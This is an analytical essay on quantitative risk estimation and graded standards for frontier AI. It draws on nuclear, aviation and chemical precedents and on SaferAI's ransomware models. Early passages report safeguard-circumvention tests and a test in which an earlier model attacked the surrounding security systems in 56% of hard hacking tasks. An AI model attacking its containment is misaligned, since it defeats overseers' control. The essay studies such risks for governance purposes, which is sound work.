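The same post contains a second judgment, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI did not estimate how much risk remained. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because Astra has other protections, such as software that monitors for misuse. It could also be higher if attackers learn from their failures.

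In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to evaluating how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary. So somebody at OpenAI presumably had to judge a likelihood before approving Astra. A quantitative standard would make them record that judgment in a form other people could examine.

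### What a written method changes

The calculation about twenty attempts is crude, but anyone can see what is wrong with it. It treats the attempts as independent and ignores the monitoring, and a critic can challenge either assumption. SaferAI complains that unexplained thresholds give critics nothing specific to dispute. An auditor with a written model can notice, without knowing the right answer, that the analysts took a refusal rate from an older version of the AI or counted one safeguard twice.

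Breaking an estimate into steps also shows where experts disagree. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a criminal group will use a new model to shut down a certain hospital this year at 1%, and another puts it at 12%. Going step by step, they may find they agree that the group has a 50% chance of obtaining the model and a 40% chance of then breaking in. But the first expert gives the group only a 5% chance of then spreading through the hospital's network, while the second gives it 60%. They disagree only about that last step, which somebody could test.

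Agreement can be misleading in the same way. Two experts might both estimate the risk at 2%, one thinking that criminals rarely try but succeed half the time (4% × 50%), the other that they often try but seldom succeed (50% × 4%). If the next model adds five percentage points to the chance of success, the first expert's estimate rises to 2.2% and the second's to 4.5%.

A total built from steps is not necessarily more accurate than a direct guess. An expert who has spent a week with a model may know things that no benchmark score captures, and the steps may interact, as when criminals launch many more attacks because attacks have become easier. A sensible standard might require both estimates and an explanation of any large gap between them.

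Agreeing on a method in advance leaves less room for motivated reasoning. Suppose five experts estimate a probability at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. Their median is 3%, their geometric mean is 4.7% and their ordinary average is 11.2%. Each method has respectable defenders, so a company that chooses after seeing the answers can report 3% instead of 11.2% without doing anything that looks improper. Collman and colleagues think competition gives AI companies strong incentives to understate risk. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes estimates in older industries being "pulled" toward the acceptable side of a target. Choosing the formula beforehand removes one opportunity to do this, although the company can still pick experts it expects to give low estimates.

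Common requirements would make it easier to compare developers. One developer might report a 10% chance that a novice completes a task in a single attempt, and another a 41% chance that a novice completes it within a week. These results are the same if novices make five independent attempts a week. A standard could specify the unit, the type of user and the time allowed.

Under the nuclear standard, two plants can meet the same requirement with different methods, which makes their numbers harder to compare. An AI standard on that model would do more to improve the scope and documentation of estimates than to make the estimates agree.

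### What the grade adds

An ungraded standard could achieve everything described so far, but grades also show readers what an estimate can be used for. Critics worry that people will rely too heavily on weak numbers, and supporters can answer that a low grade is a warning against doing so.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know the chance that someone with no hacking experience can use its AI model to get from one computer on a company's network to another. The best estimate is 30% at all three grades.

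| Grade | Evidence behind the 30% | Range | Decisions it may support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two employees read the model's benchmark scores and write down their reasoning and assumptions | 5–70% | Screening: what to test next, and whether to add temporary precautions |
| 2 | Ten experts, half of them outsiders, answer separately, discuss their reasons and revise their answers; the developer fixes the questions and the formula for combining them beforehand | 15–50% | Choosing between safeguards; a limited release to vetted testers |
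| 3 | An experiment assigns 200 novices at random to work with or without the AI on a realistic test network, and outside reviewers check the design and data | 22–40% | One input to a decision on general release |

In the experiment, 30 of the 100 novices with AI succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. This comparison also gives an estimate of uplift, 20 percentage points with a range of roughly 9 to 31. The employees in the first row have no comparison group, so their figure does not show how much of the 30% is due to the AI.

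Even a Grade 3 estimate applies only to this step. The test network may lack a security team that responds during the attack, and the criminals still have to get in and do some damage. If a developer had a Grade 3 estimate for one step and Grade 1 guesses for the others, describing the whole risk model as Grade 3 would be misleading. Nuclear reviewers avoid this problem by not giving an overall grade.

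A company might use a low grade as an excuse to ignore bad news. An alarming estimate from two employees is weak evidence, but it may be all the evidence there is in the first few days, when a precaution is most useful. So the standards should probably require stronger evidence for reassurance than for caution. A Grade 1 estimate would then be enough to justify a pause like OpenAI's in August, while a general release would need a better one. Otherwise, a developer could avoid acting on its worst risks by never paying to study them.

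### Earlier attempts to grade risk analysis

Engineers sorted risk analyses by sophistication long before anyone modeled the risks of AI. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty and discusses both deterministic and probabilistic methods. In the earlier reactor example, a deterministic analyst might assume the valve sticks and ask whether the plant survives. A probabilistic analyst might estimate that it sticks one time in 1,000. A full analysis, which Paté-Cornell calls two-tier, would also cover uncertainty about that probability, since the true rate might be one in 300 or one in 3,000.

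A full analysis can be complex and expensive, so she considers when and why it is worth doing. Rigor grades also depend on the idea that the effort should suit the decision. But a sophisticated treatment of uncertainty can still rest on poor evidence. The two employees in the example could draw an elaborate probability distribution around their guess without learning anything about novices.

Rae and colleagues, then computer scientists at the University of York, grade the quality of quantitative risk assessments more directly. They list the flaws that can undermine an assessment and sort them into four levels by seriousness. An assessment reaches a higher level only if it has none of the flaws at the levels below.

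- Level One, "Unrepeatable": the record is too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct the work. The analysts may have left out their sources, scope or methods.
- Level Two, "Invalid": errors in the analysis swamp the uncertainty it is supposed to describe. It may ignore human error, lack peer review or land suspiciously close to a required target.
- Level Three, "Valid but inaccurate": the remaining flaws may distort the result but probably don't dominate it.
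- Level Four, "Accurate but challengeable": competent people can still disagree, because the available data and science do not settle the matter.

Rae and colleagues add an ideal level, which they consider unattainable. One of the Level Three flaws is treating related events as independent. They once came across an estimate that a mechanical containment system would fail one time in 10⁷², because the analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. A failure rate of one in a million for each bolt gives that figure. A single bad batch of bolts would invalidate the estimate. Most current AI risk models also treat their parameters as independent, so few would get past Level Three. OpenAI's August announcement would be at Level One if it were treated as a risk assessment, but OpenAI did not claim it was one.

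As an assessment moves up the levels, more people can safely use it for more purposes. Rae and colleagues think a competent engineer can make some use of a flawed assessment if its documentation reveals the flaws, but nobody can safely use one that is inadequately documented. This supports starting an AI standard with routine requirements, such as recording sources, scope and methods, which developers could meet now even if nobody yet knows how to earn the top grade.

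The evidence for the maturity model, which Rae and colleagues describe as a hypothesis, is limited. They checked it against nine published peer reviews of risk assessments and found all but two of the listed flaws in at least one review. But they had added new flaws to the list as they found them, so the list was bound to fit the reviews it was drawn from. In one of the nine cases, a US government assessment of gluten in food, one reviewer found mainly Level One flaws and another mainly Level Four. Rae and colleagues may well be right to suggest that fixing the Level One flaws would probably make the second reviewer's comments irrelevant, but a developer in that position could still get a very different grade depending on who did the review.

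### Does structure improve expert judgment?

Experts' answers are often the only data for the steps that matter most in an AI risk model. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal procedures, training in giving well-calibrated probabilities, and varied panels so that individual biases average out. They cite work by Roger Cooke, among others, a mathematician who developed a way of weighting experts by performance instead of counting everyone equally.

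In Cooke's method, an analyst first asks experts questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. An expert is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true answer nine times out of ten. If only four of ten ranges contain it, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst then gives the better performers more weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet.

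The weights can make a large difference. If one expert puts the chance that a novice succeeds at 10% and another at 50%, an equal average is 30%. If the first did much better on the test questions and gets 90% of the weight, the average falls to 14%. This weighting is attractive for a graded standard because a reviewer can check the basis for the weights, which they couldn't do if told only that leading experts were consulted.

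But the method assumes that skill at the test questions carries over to the real one. Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more severe version of this problem about forecasters. Someone who knows how often companies fall for fraudulent emails may predict next year's figure well but still misjudge how an unreleased AI will change it. The weights are more informative when the test questions are closer to the step in the risk model, so a standard could give a higher grade for using closer questions.

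The chemical industry offers a discouraging precedent. Rae and colleagues describe exercises in which several teams used formal methods and the same data about a plant to estimate the likelihood of the same event, such as a gas release that kills civilians. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and in some cases by as much as a million, so formal methods alone did not produce agreement.

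The teams were free to choose their methods, which is some support for common requirements, but not strong support, because the exercises had no comparison group required to use the same method. A standard modeled on the nuclear one would also leave teams largely free to choose. Rae and colleagues looked for evidence that putting numbers on risks makes systems safer than similar work without numbers. In 2014 they found that practitioners believed it did, but that nobody had tested this scientifically. They think quantitative assessment probably helps when done well.

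### Consistency without accuracy

A graded standard could discipline developers' judgment enough to make their estimates agree without making them accurate. The estimates might all be wrong in the same way, and without feedback the developers would never find out.

Even nuclear power has the feedback problem. Rae and colleagues point out that if analysts predict one accident every million years, 40 years without an accident at a plant is almost no evidence that they are right. The chance of an accident-free 40 years is 99.996% if the prediction is correct, and still 99.6% if the plant is a hundred times more dangerous. Rae and colleagues reject the claim that total risk figures are accurate enough to compare with a safety target, and their main evidence is the spread between the chemical teams' estimates.

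Rae and colleagues also mention an advantage of disagreement that supporters of standards tend to overlook. When several teams assess the same system in different ways, each may notice dangers that the others miss, even if their totals differ widely. Rae and colleagues suggest that commissioning several such assessments could be a cost-effective way to learn about safety. A standard that made everyone build the same risk model would lose this advantage. It would also make developers' estimates seem to confirm each other independently when they shared the same mistakes.

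I think the objection defeats one claim supporters might make, that a high grade shows a number is right. A grade can only show that the analysts did what people know how to do. The objection is less damaging to the rest of the case, because reviewers can detect many errors without waiting for a catastrophe. A reviewer could have questioned the twelve bolts on the day the report came out. The same goes for a missing safeguard, an outdated test result or a range dropped from the summary.

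Avoiding numbers does not make a developer's risk judgments easier to check. No feedback will show whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently" minimized the risk of a very rare disaster, and without a number it is even harder to establish what would count as an error. Rae and colleagues think many of the flaws they list apply equally to assessments without numbers, and they do not recommend such assessments as an alternative.

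The defensible version of the discipline argument is fairly modest. A standard should require developers to show their reasoning, set their procedures in advance and use comparable definitions, but it should leave them free to build different models. This makes their results somewhat less comparable, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff while nobody knows which method is best.

### The cost of waiting

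Companies keep making decisions while the argument continues. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A standard for how to support the finding about safeguards might not have changed it, but would have given outsiders a basis for disputing it.

Auditors will need criteria by 2028, when Illinois's SB 315 starts to require audits. They can check whether a company followed its own safety framework without any view on how to estimate risk. But without common criteria for judging whether the company had good grounds for calling a risk low, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.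 It is hard to imagine how experts could audit the models without some agreement on what a sound model contains.

Standards also take time to test. The nuclear committee first planned a two-year trial for its Level 2 document. If an AI trial began in October 2026 and lasted only that long, it would end in October 2028, and nobody has a draft ready to try. Waiting for the science to settle before starting work is therefore risky.

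Bad criteria could be worse than none if a legislature wrote them into law and companies built their procedures around them. But if a standard is postponed, auditors will soon be using their own checklists or their clients', and whichever becomes customary will be the standard, without the public comment and trial period a standards committee would have given it.

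## Positions between waiting and standardizing now

Several options lie between postponing a graded standard and adopting a full one. Developers could use risk estimates as one consideration among several, or report them in broad bands. A standards body could grade the work behind a safety claim without asking for a probability, or issue a standard on a trial basis. Each option avoids part of the objection but has its own weakness.

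### Estimates that inform a decision without making it

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are right in principle, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to depend on them. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

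Suppose a company decides that its model must not add more than $5 million a year to hospitals' ransomware losses. In the earlier example, criminals made 100 attacks a year, one in five succeeded, and the losses came to $10 million. If the model raises only the success rate, each extra percentage point adds $500,000, so a 30% success rate would bring losses to $15 million, the most the company allows. The company would ask experts what score on a hacking test corresponds to that rate and use that score as its capability threshold. It could then test new models against the threshold without estimating the risk again each time.

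But the threshold is only as reliable as the risk model used to set it. If the AI also made attacks cheaper, and criminals attempted 150 a year as a result, losses would reach $15 million even with the success rate still at 20%. A company that had overlooked this effect would release the model because its hacking score would be below the threshold.

The main argument for starting from risk is that society cares about harm, and a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let a company be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone could achieve this. A risk threshold adds a commitment to act on the estimate, and requires deciding what is acceptable before anyone sees the result. It also leaves companies free to choose their safeguards, so regulators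 don't have to prescribe measures that may soon be out of date.

Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to draw on, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. General-purpose AI, like electricity, also has more consequences than its supplier could foresee or fairly answer for. Koessler and colleagues would therefore limit the scope of the thresholds, perhaps to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company that built on the model could be held accountable.

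A quantitative standard requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one survey found limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Some argue that this difficulty is a reason to begin the discussion soon, while there is time to have it properly. A standard also needs a baseline for measuring added harm. If each developer counts only the harm its model would add beyond that of the models competitors are about to release anyway, all of them can justify releasing something dangerous.

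Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds a threshold might have to commission further tests from outsiders, or tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

When they wrote, in June 2024, three AI companies had published policies with capability thresholds, and regulators had not yet used such thresholds. Since then, California has required frontier developers to assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover severe harms. Researchers have also developed better tools. Besides SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues describe a January 2026 proposal to set risk thresholds with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. But Jackson and colleagues also report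 that the thresholds in use are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and OpenAI's decisions about Astra fit that pattern. The law now relies more on thresholds than it did in 2024, but companies have made much less progress in supporting them with estimates.

The weakness of this position is that "inform" can mean very little. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if it has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable. At the moment, a company can nearly always claim this. Rigor grades could make the excuse harder to use. For example, a company might be free to overrule a Grade 1 estimate but have to explain in writing why it disregarded a Grade 3. Koessler and colleagues do not propose grades, but they do want companies to rely more on risk estimates as these become more reliable, which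 requires a way to tell when they have.

### Bands in place of point probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) still uses estimates, but not exact figures, because no one knows enough to assign a precise probability to an event without historical data.

In the PRA for AI framework, an assessor starts from a feature of the system, such as its knowledge of cybersecurity, and builds a scenario in which that feature leads to harm. The assessor then splits the scenario into steps: whether the AI has the capability, whether somebody misuses it, and whether the misuse causes harm. After estimating the steps, the assessor assigns the outcome to one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, the third at 700 deaths, and the highest at 500 million deaths.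 Most of the likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. The top one runs from one in ten to certainty, and the next from one in 100 to one in ten. A table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

This can make some disagreements about likelihood irrelevant. Suppose two assessors consider a ransomware scenario that would cost hospitals $12.5 million. One puts the chance at 5% and the other at 60%. These estimates fall in different likelihood bands, but both give risk level 4 in the table. If the scenario would kill 1,000 people instead, the estimates give levels 6 and 7, so the disagreement matters a little.

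When a team does the assessment, its members estimate separately, discuss any large differences, and use the highest estimate that remains. The final report card gives the highest risk level found in each area of the system, so a long list of minor scenarios cannot lower the rating set by a serious one. Scenarios are not added together either, so ten separate level 4 scenarios in one area still produce a 4.

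Recording an estimate as a band reduces false precision, but the band can still be narrower than the evidence justifies. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. That range covers three likelihood bands, so an assessor who picks one of them overstates how precise the estimate is. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed width is a simplification, which spares assessors from working out a separate range for every estimate. But they require assessors to record the quality of their evidence and how far the result depends on critical assumptions.

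Scenarios with the same risk level can also differ greatly in expected deaths. A 2% chance of one death and a one-in-20,000 chance of 3 million deaths are both level 4, although the expected number of deaths is 0.02 in the first case and 150 in the second. A regulator could not apply a limit on expected deaths using the risk level alone and would have to go back to the scenarios, which the framework keeps on file.

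The compression is greatest for the worst harms. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, which corresponds to levels 8 and 9 in the table. The comparison is loose, because the tournament covered all AI until 2100 and the framework is for assessing a particular system over a set period. Nobody has to settle whether 0.25% or 12% is right if levels 8 and 9 call for the same precautions. But the difference is crucial if the decision depends on weighing the risk against the benefits of releasing the AI, and the bands are too coarse to show it.

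The framework has eleven grades of its own, called Assessment Maturity Levels, and an organization chooses one according to its resources and the system's potential impact. At the shallowest level, assessors consider broad groups of features. At the deepest, they examine individual features, how these interact, and how harm might spread through society. The levels measure how much the assessors examined. They don't measure how well the evidence supports the answer, as a rigor grade would, so a team could complete the deepest assessment using only guesses.

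Bands also leave open whether an estimate is worth making at all. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative put a version of that question to experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Its memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with the precautions for each tier specified in advance. Under this proposal, companies would use numbers where modeling is possible. If the error bars would be unacceptably large, they would use a set of representative scenarios instead, with the top tier for a scenario that could happen in full and lower tiers for partial versions of it. If even that is impossible, they would use capabilities.

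Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is well suited to quantification because the field has mature methods, a baseline of past attacks and systems for reporting incidents. Minor harms will also probably appear before major ones, giving analysts some warning, because attackers will exploit weak systems first. The severity of losing control of an AI is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary widely. They suggest that damage to fundamental rights may be inherently qualitative.

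The memo also proposes a safety margin that grows with the measurement error, which would reward better evidence. In the earlier table of rigor grades, the range for a novice's chance of success went up to 70% at Grade 1, 50% at Grade 2 and 40% at Grade 3. If a company had to show that the top of the range was below 45%, only the Grade 3 estimate would pass, so the company would have a reason to pay for the experiment. This use of grades extends the memo's proposal, which does not include grades for individual estimates.

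The convening's advice doesn't specify how large an error bar has to be before it is unacceptable, which is the most important detail. Caputo and colleagues recognize that risk managers need criteria for choosing between numbers and scenarios, but don't supply any. Until somebody does, a developer can abandon numbers whenever they are inconvenient. Error bars are also likely to be widest for the most serious harms, so companies would have numerical tiers for ransomware and verbal ones for loss of control.

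Schuett and Wisakanto both co-wrote the memo, and Wisakanto also worked on the paper by Jackson and colleagues. Because these proposals come partly from the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

### Grading the work and leaving out the probability

Aviation has the most developed system for grading rigor without numbers. Aircraft makers cannot calculate whether software meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because software has no parts whose failure rates they could combine. They follow DO-178C instead, a standard for airborne software that the US organization RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software to a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, and requires more work at higher levels.

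| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | None | 0 | No set coverage |

For example, a program might open a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is running, or if the pilot presses an override button. At Level C, one test in which the valve opens could be enough to run the relevant statement. At Level B, engineers also need a test in which it stays shut. At Level A, they must show that pressure, pump and button can each change the result while the other two stay the same. Someone who did not do the work must also check 30 of the Level A objectives, compared with two at Level D.

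Level A does not mean the software will fail less than once in a billion hours, and the drafters caution engineers against turning a level into a failure rate. Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can simply measure the rate instead: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

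The basic problem is the length of the test. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that software failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours. That is 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once. A single failure during testing would raise T to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real flights and that the software stays unchanged throughout.

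Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could get around this by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, so that a disaster would require most of them to fail together. But the combined failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently, and establishing that to the necessary accuracy would take just as much testing. Experiments had already shown that separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes.

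Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer is entitled to believe about a program after testing it. Someone who starts with no particular opinion and sees the program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of surviving another 1,000. The observer could finish that test convinced that the program will run for a billion hours only if they were nearly convinced at the start. Testing can support more modest claims, but not the extremely low failure rates that aviation needs.

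AI developers can run some tests much faster than aircraft makers can. If a safeguard blocked all of three million test attempts to get around it, that would support a claim that it fails less than once in a million attempts. But this holds only if real attempts resemble the tests, and they may not, because attackers look for methods the testers missed.

An AI standard modeled on DO-178C would require more work from developers whose systems could do more damage, without requiring them to estimate how likely that damage is. For a system that might help someone cause mass deaths, it could require written scenarios, independent testers and outside review of the safeguards. None of the groups discussed here proposes exactly this. Caputo and colleagues come closest. They consider having regulators mandate particular safeguards for each tier, and think this may be preferable while the science of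 measuring safeguards is immature.

This position avoids the complaint about false precision because it gives no number to misread. Its main weakness is that nobody can say how much the extra work improves safety. Airliners' good safety record suggests that the method helps, but aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, so the record doesn't show how much the software standard, DO-178C, contributed. Much of the required work also has no obvious equivalent in AI. Under DO-178C, engineers trace code back to written requirements, but nobody wrote a requirement for each of the billions of parameters in a neural network.

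Grading by consequence might also fail to distinguish between AI systems. An aircraft maker can assign the flight controls to Level A and the in-flight entertainment system to Level E, while a general-purpose model could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe in so many ways that every advanced model might end up at the top level. The developer would then know that it had to do all the work the standard required, but would still have no way to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough.

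### A standard on trial, or reporting first

Nuclear engineers faced a problem similar to the one in AI with newer reactor types, including those cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. These had little operating experience, and some existed only on paper. ASME and ANS issued a risk assessment standard for them in 2013, for trial use. Designers tried it on several reactors, the committee revised it, and an approved edition followed in 2021. The NRC endorsed that edition in 2022, with some conditions, in a guide also issued for trial use.

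The committee could not rely on "core damage", the usual measure of a bad outcome, because the fuel in some molten salt reactors is already liquid and the term does not mean what it does in an ordinary plant. Analysts instead estimate the frequency of each sequence of events and the radioactive release that would result. If a plant hasn't been built yet, they record the assumptions they use in place of missing data. AI analysts similarly need measures that fit many kinds of harm and a way to assess systems that nobody has deployed yet. But the reactor designers understood the physics of their machines much better than AI developers understand their models.

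A trial of an AI standard might begin with a single subject, such as ransomware. Several developers would apply the draft to the same scenario, and two groups of reviewers would grade each estimate without seeing each other's results. Comparing the grades would give the committee direct evidence about whether a grade depends on the reviewer, as it seemed to in the gluten assessment that Rae and colleagues examined. The committee could then remove requirements that no developer could meet and rewrite those that the reviewers interpreted differently.

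The trial for newer reactors took about eight years, and AI systems may change radically in that time. A shorter trial carries a different risk. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't define "state of the art", so regulators might treat the only published draft as the definition, even if it was labeled for trial use. The draft would then become binding before the committee had learned anything from the trial. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating that following the draft neither proves nor disproves compliance.

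A more cautious version of this position would postpone standards for risk estimates and start with standards for reporting the test results that go into them. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants saw better standards for reporting evaluations as a meaningful near-term contribution. The participants complained that organizations underreport results and have no common template, which makes models hard to compare. This order also fits NIST's judgment that process is the part of AI risk management most ready for a standard.

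A reporting standard would bring immediate benefits. It could require developers to state how many tests are behind a result such as Astra's clean record on attacking security systems, along with the model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts allowed and the safeguards switched on. Developers could provide all this without agreeing on any probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording each assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it and the analysts' confidence in it. Developers would revisit the assumptions on fixed dates and also when something relevant changed, such as the release of a much more capable AI. The paper calls for research on how much detail and accuracy a risk model needs for different purposes. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce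 it most. They would then be good enough for choosing a safeguard but not for showing that the damage was below a limit. This reasoning is close to that behind rigor grades, although Jackson and colleagues do not propose them.

Reporting standards have the fewest opponents because they resolve the fewest disputed questions. Even a fully documented score on a hacking test doesn't establish whether criminals will succeed 20% or 30% of the time. If developers and regulators grew comfortable with well-reported capability tests, they might go no further, and companies would continue to judge the likelihood of harm in private.

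### Which acts each position allows now

The positions differ most on the third and fourth acts, grading estimates and letting a risk threshold decide deployment.

| Position | Make an estimate | Publish it | Standardize and grade it | Let a risk threshold decide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform capability thresholds (Koessler and colleagues) | Yes | Regulators can demand it; publication left open | Not proposed, but compatible | No |
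| Use bands (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Yes, in bands | Possible, as a report card with reasons | Common scales and records; grades for depth only | Only alongside other evidence |
| Quantify where error bars are tolerable (Caputo and colleagues) | Yes, for suitable risks | Yes, at least the resulting tier | Standardize tiers; no grades for estimates | Yes, with a safety margin |
| Grade the work, as in DO-178C | Not required | Nothing to publish | Grade the work, not an estimate | No |
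| Issue a trial-use standard | Yes | Optional | Yes, without binding anyone | No |
| Standardize reporting first (Jackson and colleagues) | Yes | Broad findings; sensitive details to trusted bodies | Test reports only, for now | Not until estimates improve |

Only the Oxford memo would permit or forbid a model's release based on a number alone, and only for risks that analysts can estimate reasonably well. A critic whose main objection is to that use of numbers could accept any of the other positions, including a trial of a graded standard.

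## Whether AI risk estimates can be checked against anything

Most of these positions require a risk estimate, and grading estimates would mean more if people could sometimes discover that a highly graded one was wrong. Jackson and colleagues explain why that is difficult. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, and there are few well-documented near misses to use instead. Showing that a model is valid requires comparing it with the outcomes it is built to prevent.

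The experts at their workshop did not find a way out of this dilemma. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk assessment does not have to predict the future perfectly, only to help people make reasonable decisions. A model can still fail this lower standard. If its estimate is 1,000 times too low, for example, a company could release a system it should have kept back. They suggest testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. The models of AI-enabled cyberattacks that SaferAI published in December 2025 are a good test of this approach, because cybercrime leaves more records than most of the harms people fear from AI.

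### How SaferAI built its models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly damage that attackers could do with AI's help. They modeled nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method, which ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They found that current AI raised the risk in seven of the nine, but this result is not evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because they had left out attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference.

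The second step divides each risk into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Murray and colleagues break down the chance of success further, using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques. They assume that an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through every necessary stage.

Next they set a baseline without AI. In the scenario they describe most fully, ten criminal groups use ransomware against small businesses, and each group makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt has nine stages that could fail. The chance of getting through any one of them is between 50% and 90%, which leaves a 6.4% chance of getting through all nine. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. So:

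10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two benchmarks of what AI can do, chosen from more than 20. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The researchers matched each factor to one of the two, but some of the matches are poor. For example, they used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles have some bearing on how well criminals can lock up a victim's files, though they acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal.

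SaferAI then asked cybersecurity experts to link benchmark scores to real attacks. It approached 43, and nine took part. For each factor, they imagined AI systems that could complete progressively harder tasks. For each system, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert could have to give 50 sets of estimates. Afterward, they discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and revised their answers.

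This took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step is a simulation that combines the estimates. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. After many thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives a range for the total.

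### A range that almost any outcome would fit

Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on the small-business scenario to compare them with the human experts. The table shows the simulated experts' estimates. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Quantity | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that completes both benchmarks |
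|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.7 million ($0.3–1.8 million) | $0.8 million ($0.4–1.5 million) |
| Total damage per year | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The $103 million figure isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because the baseline multiplies single best guesses together, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average must be much higher. Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing averages. On that measure, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

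In the middle column, the top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. Losses from these attacks of either $50 million or $1 billion next year would fit both columns. The test is weaker still because the ranges describe uncertainty about the average year, and actual losses would fluctuate around that average. So even perfect records of ransomware losses would rarely show that one of these estimates was wrong. Being honest about uncertainty has this drawback because it can require a wide range, which is harder to prove wrong than a narrow one.

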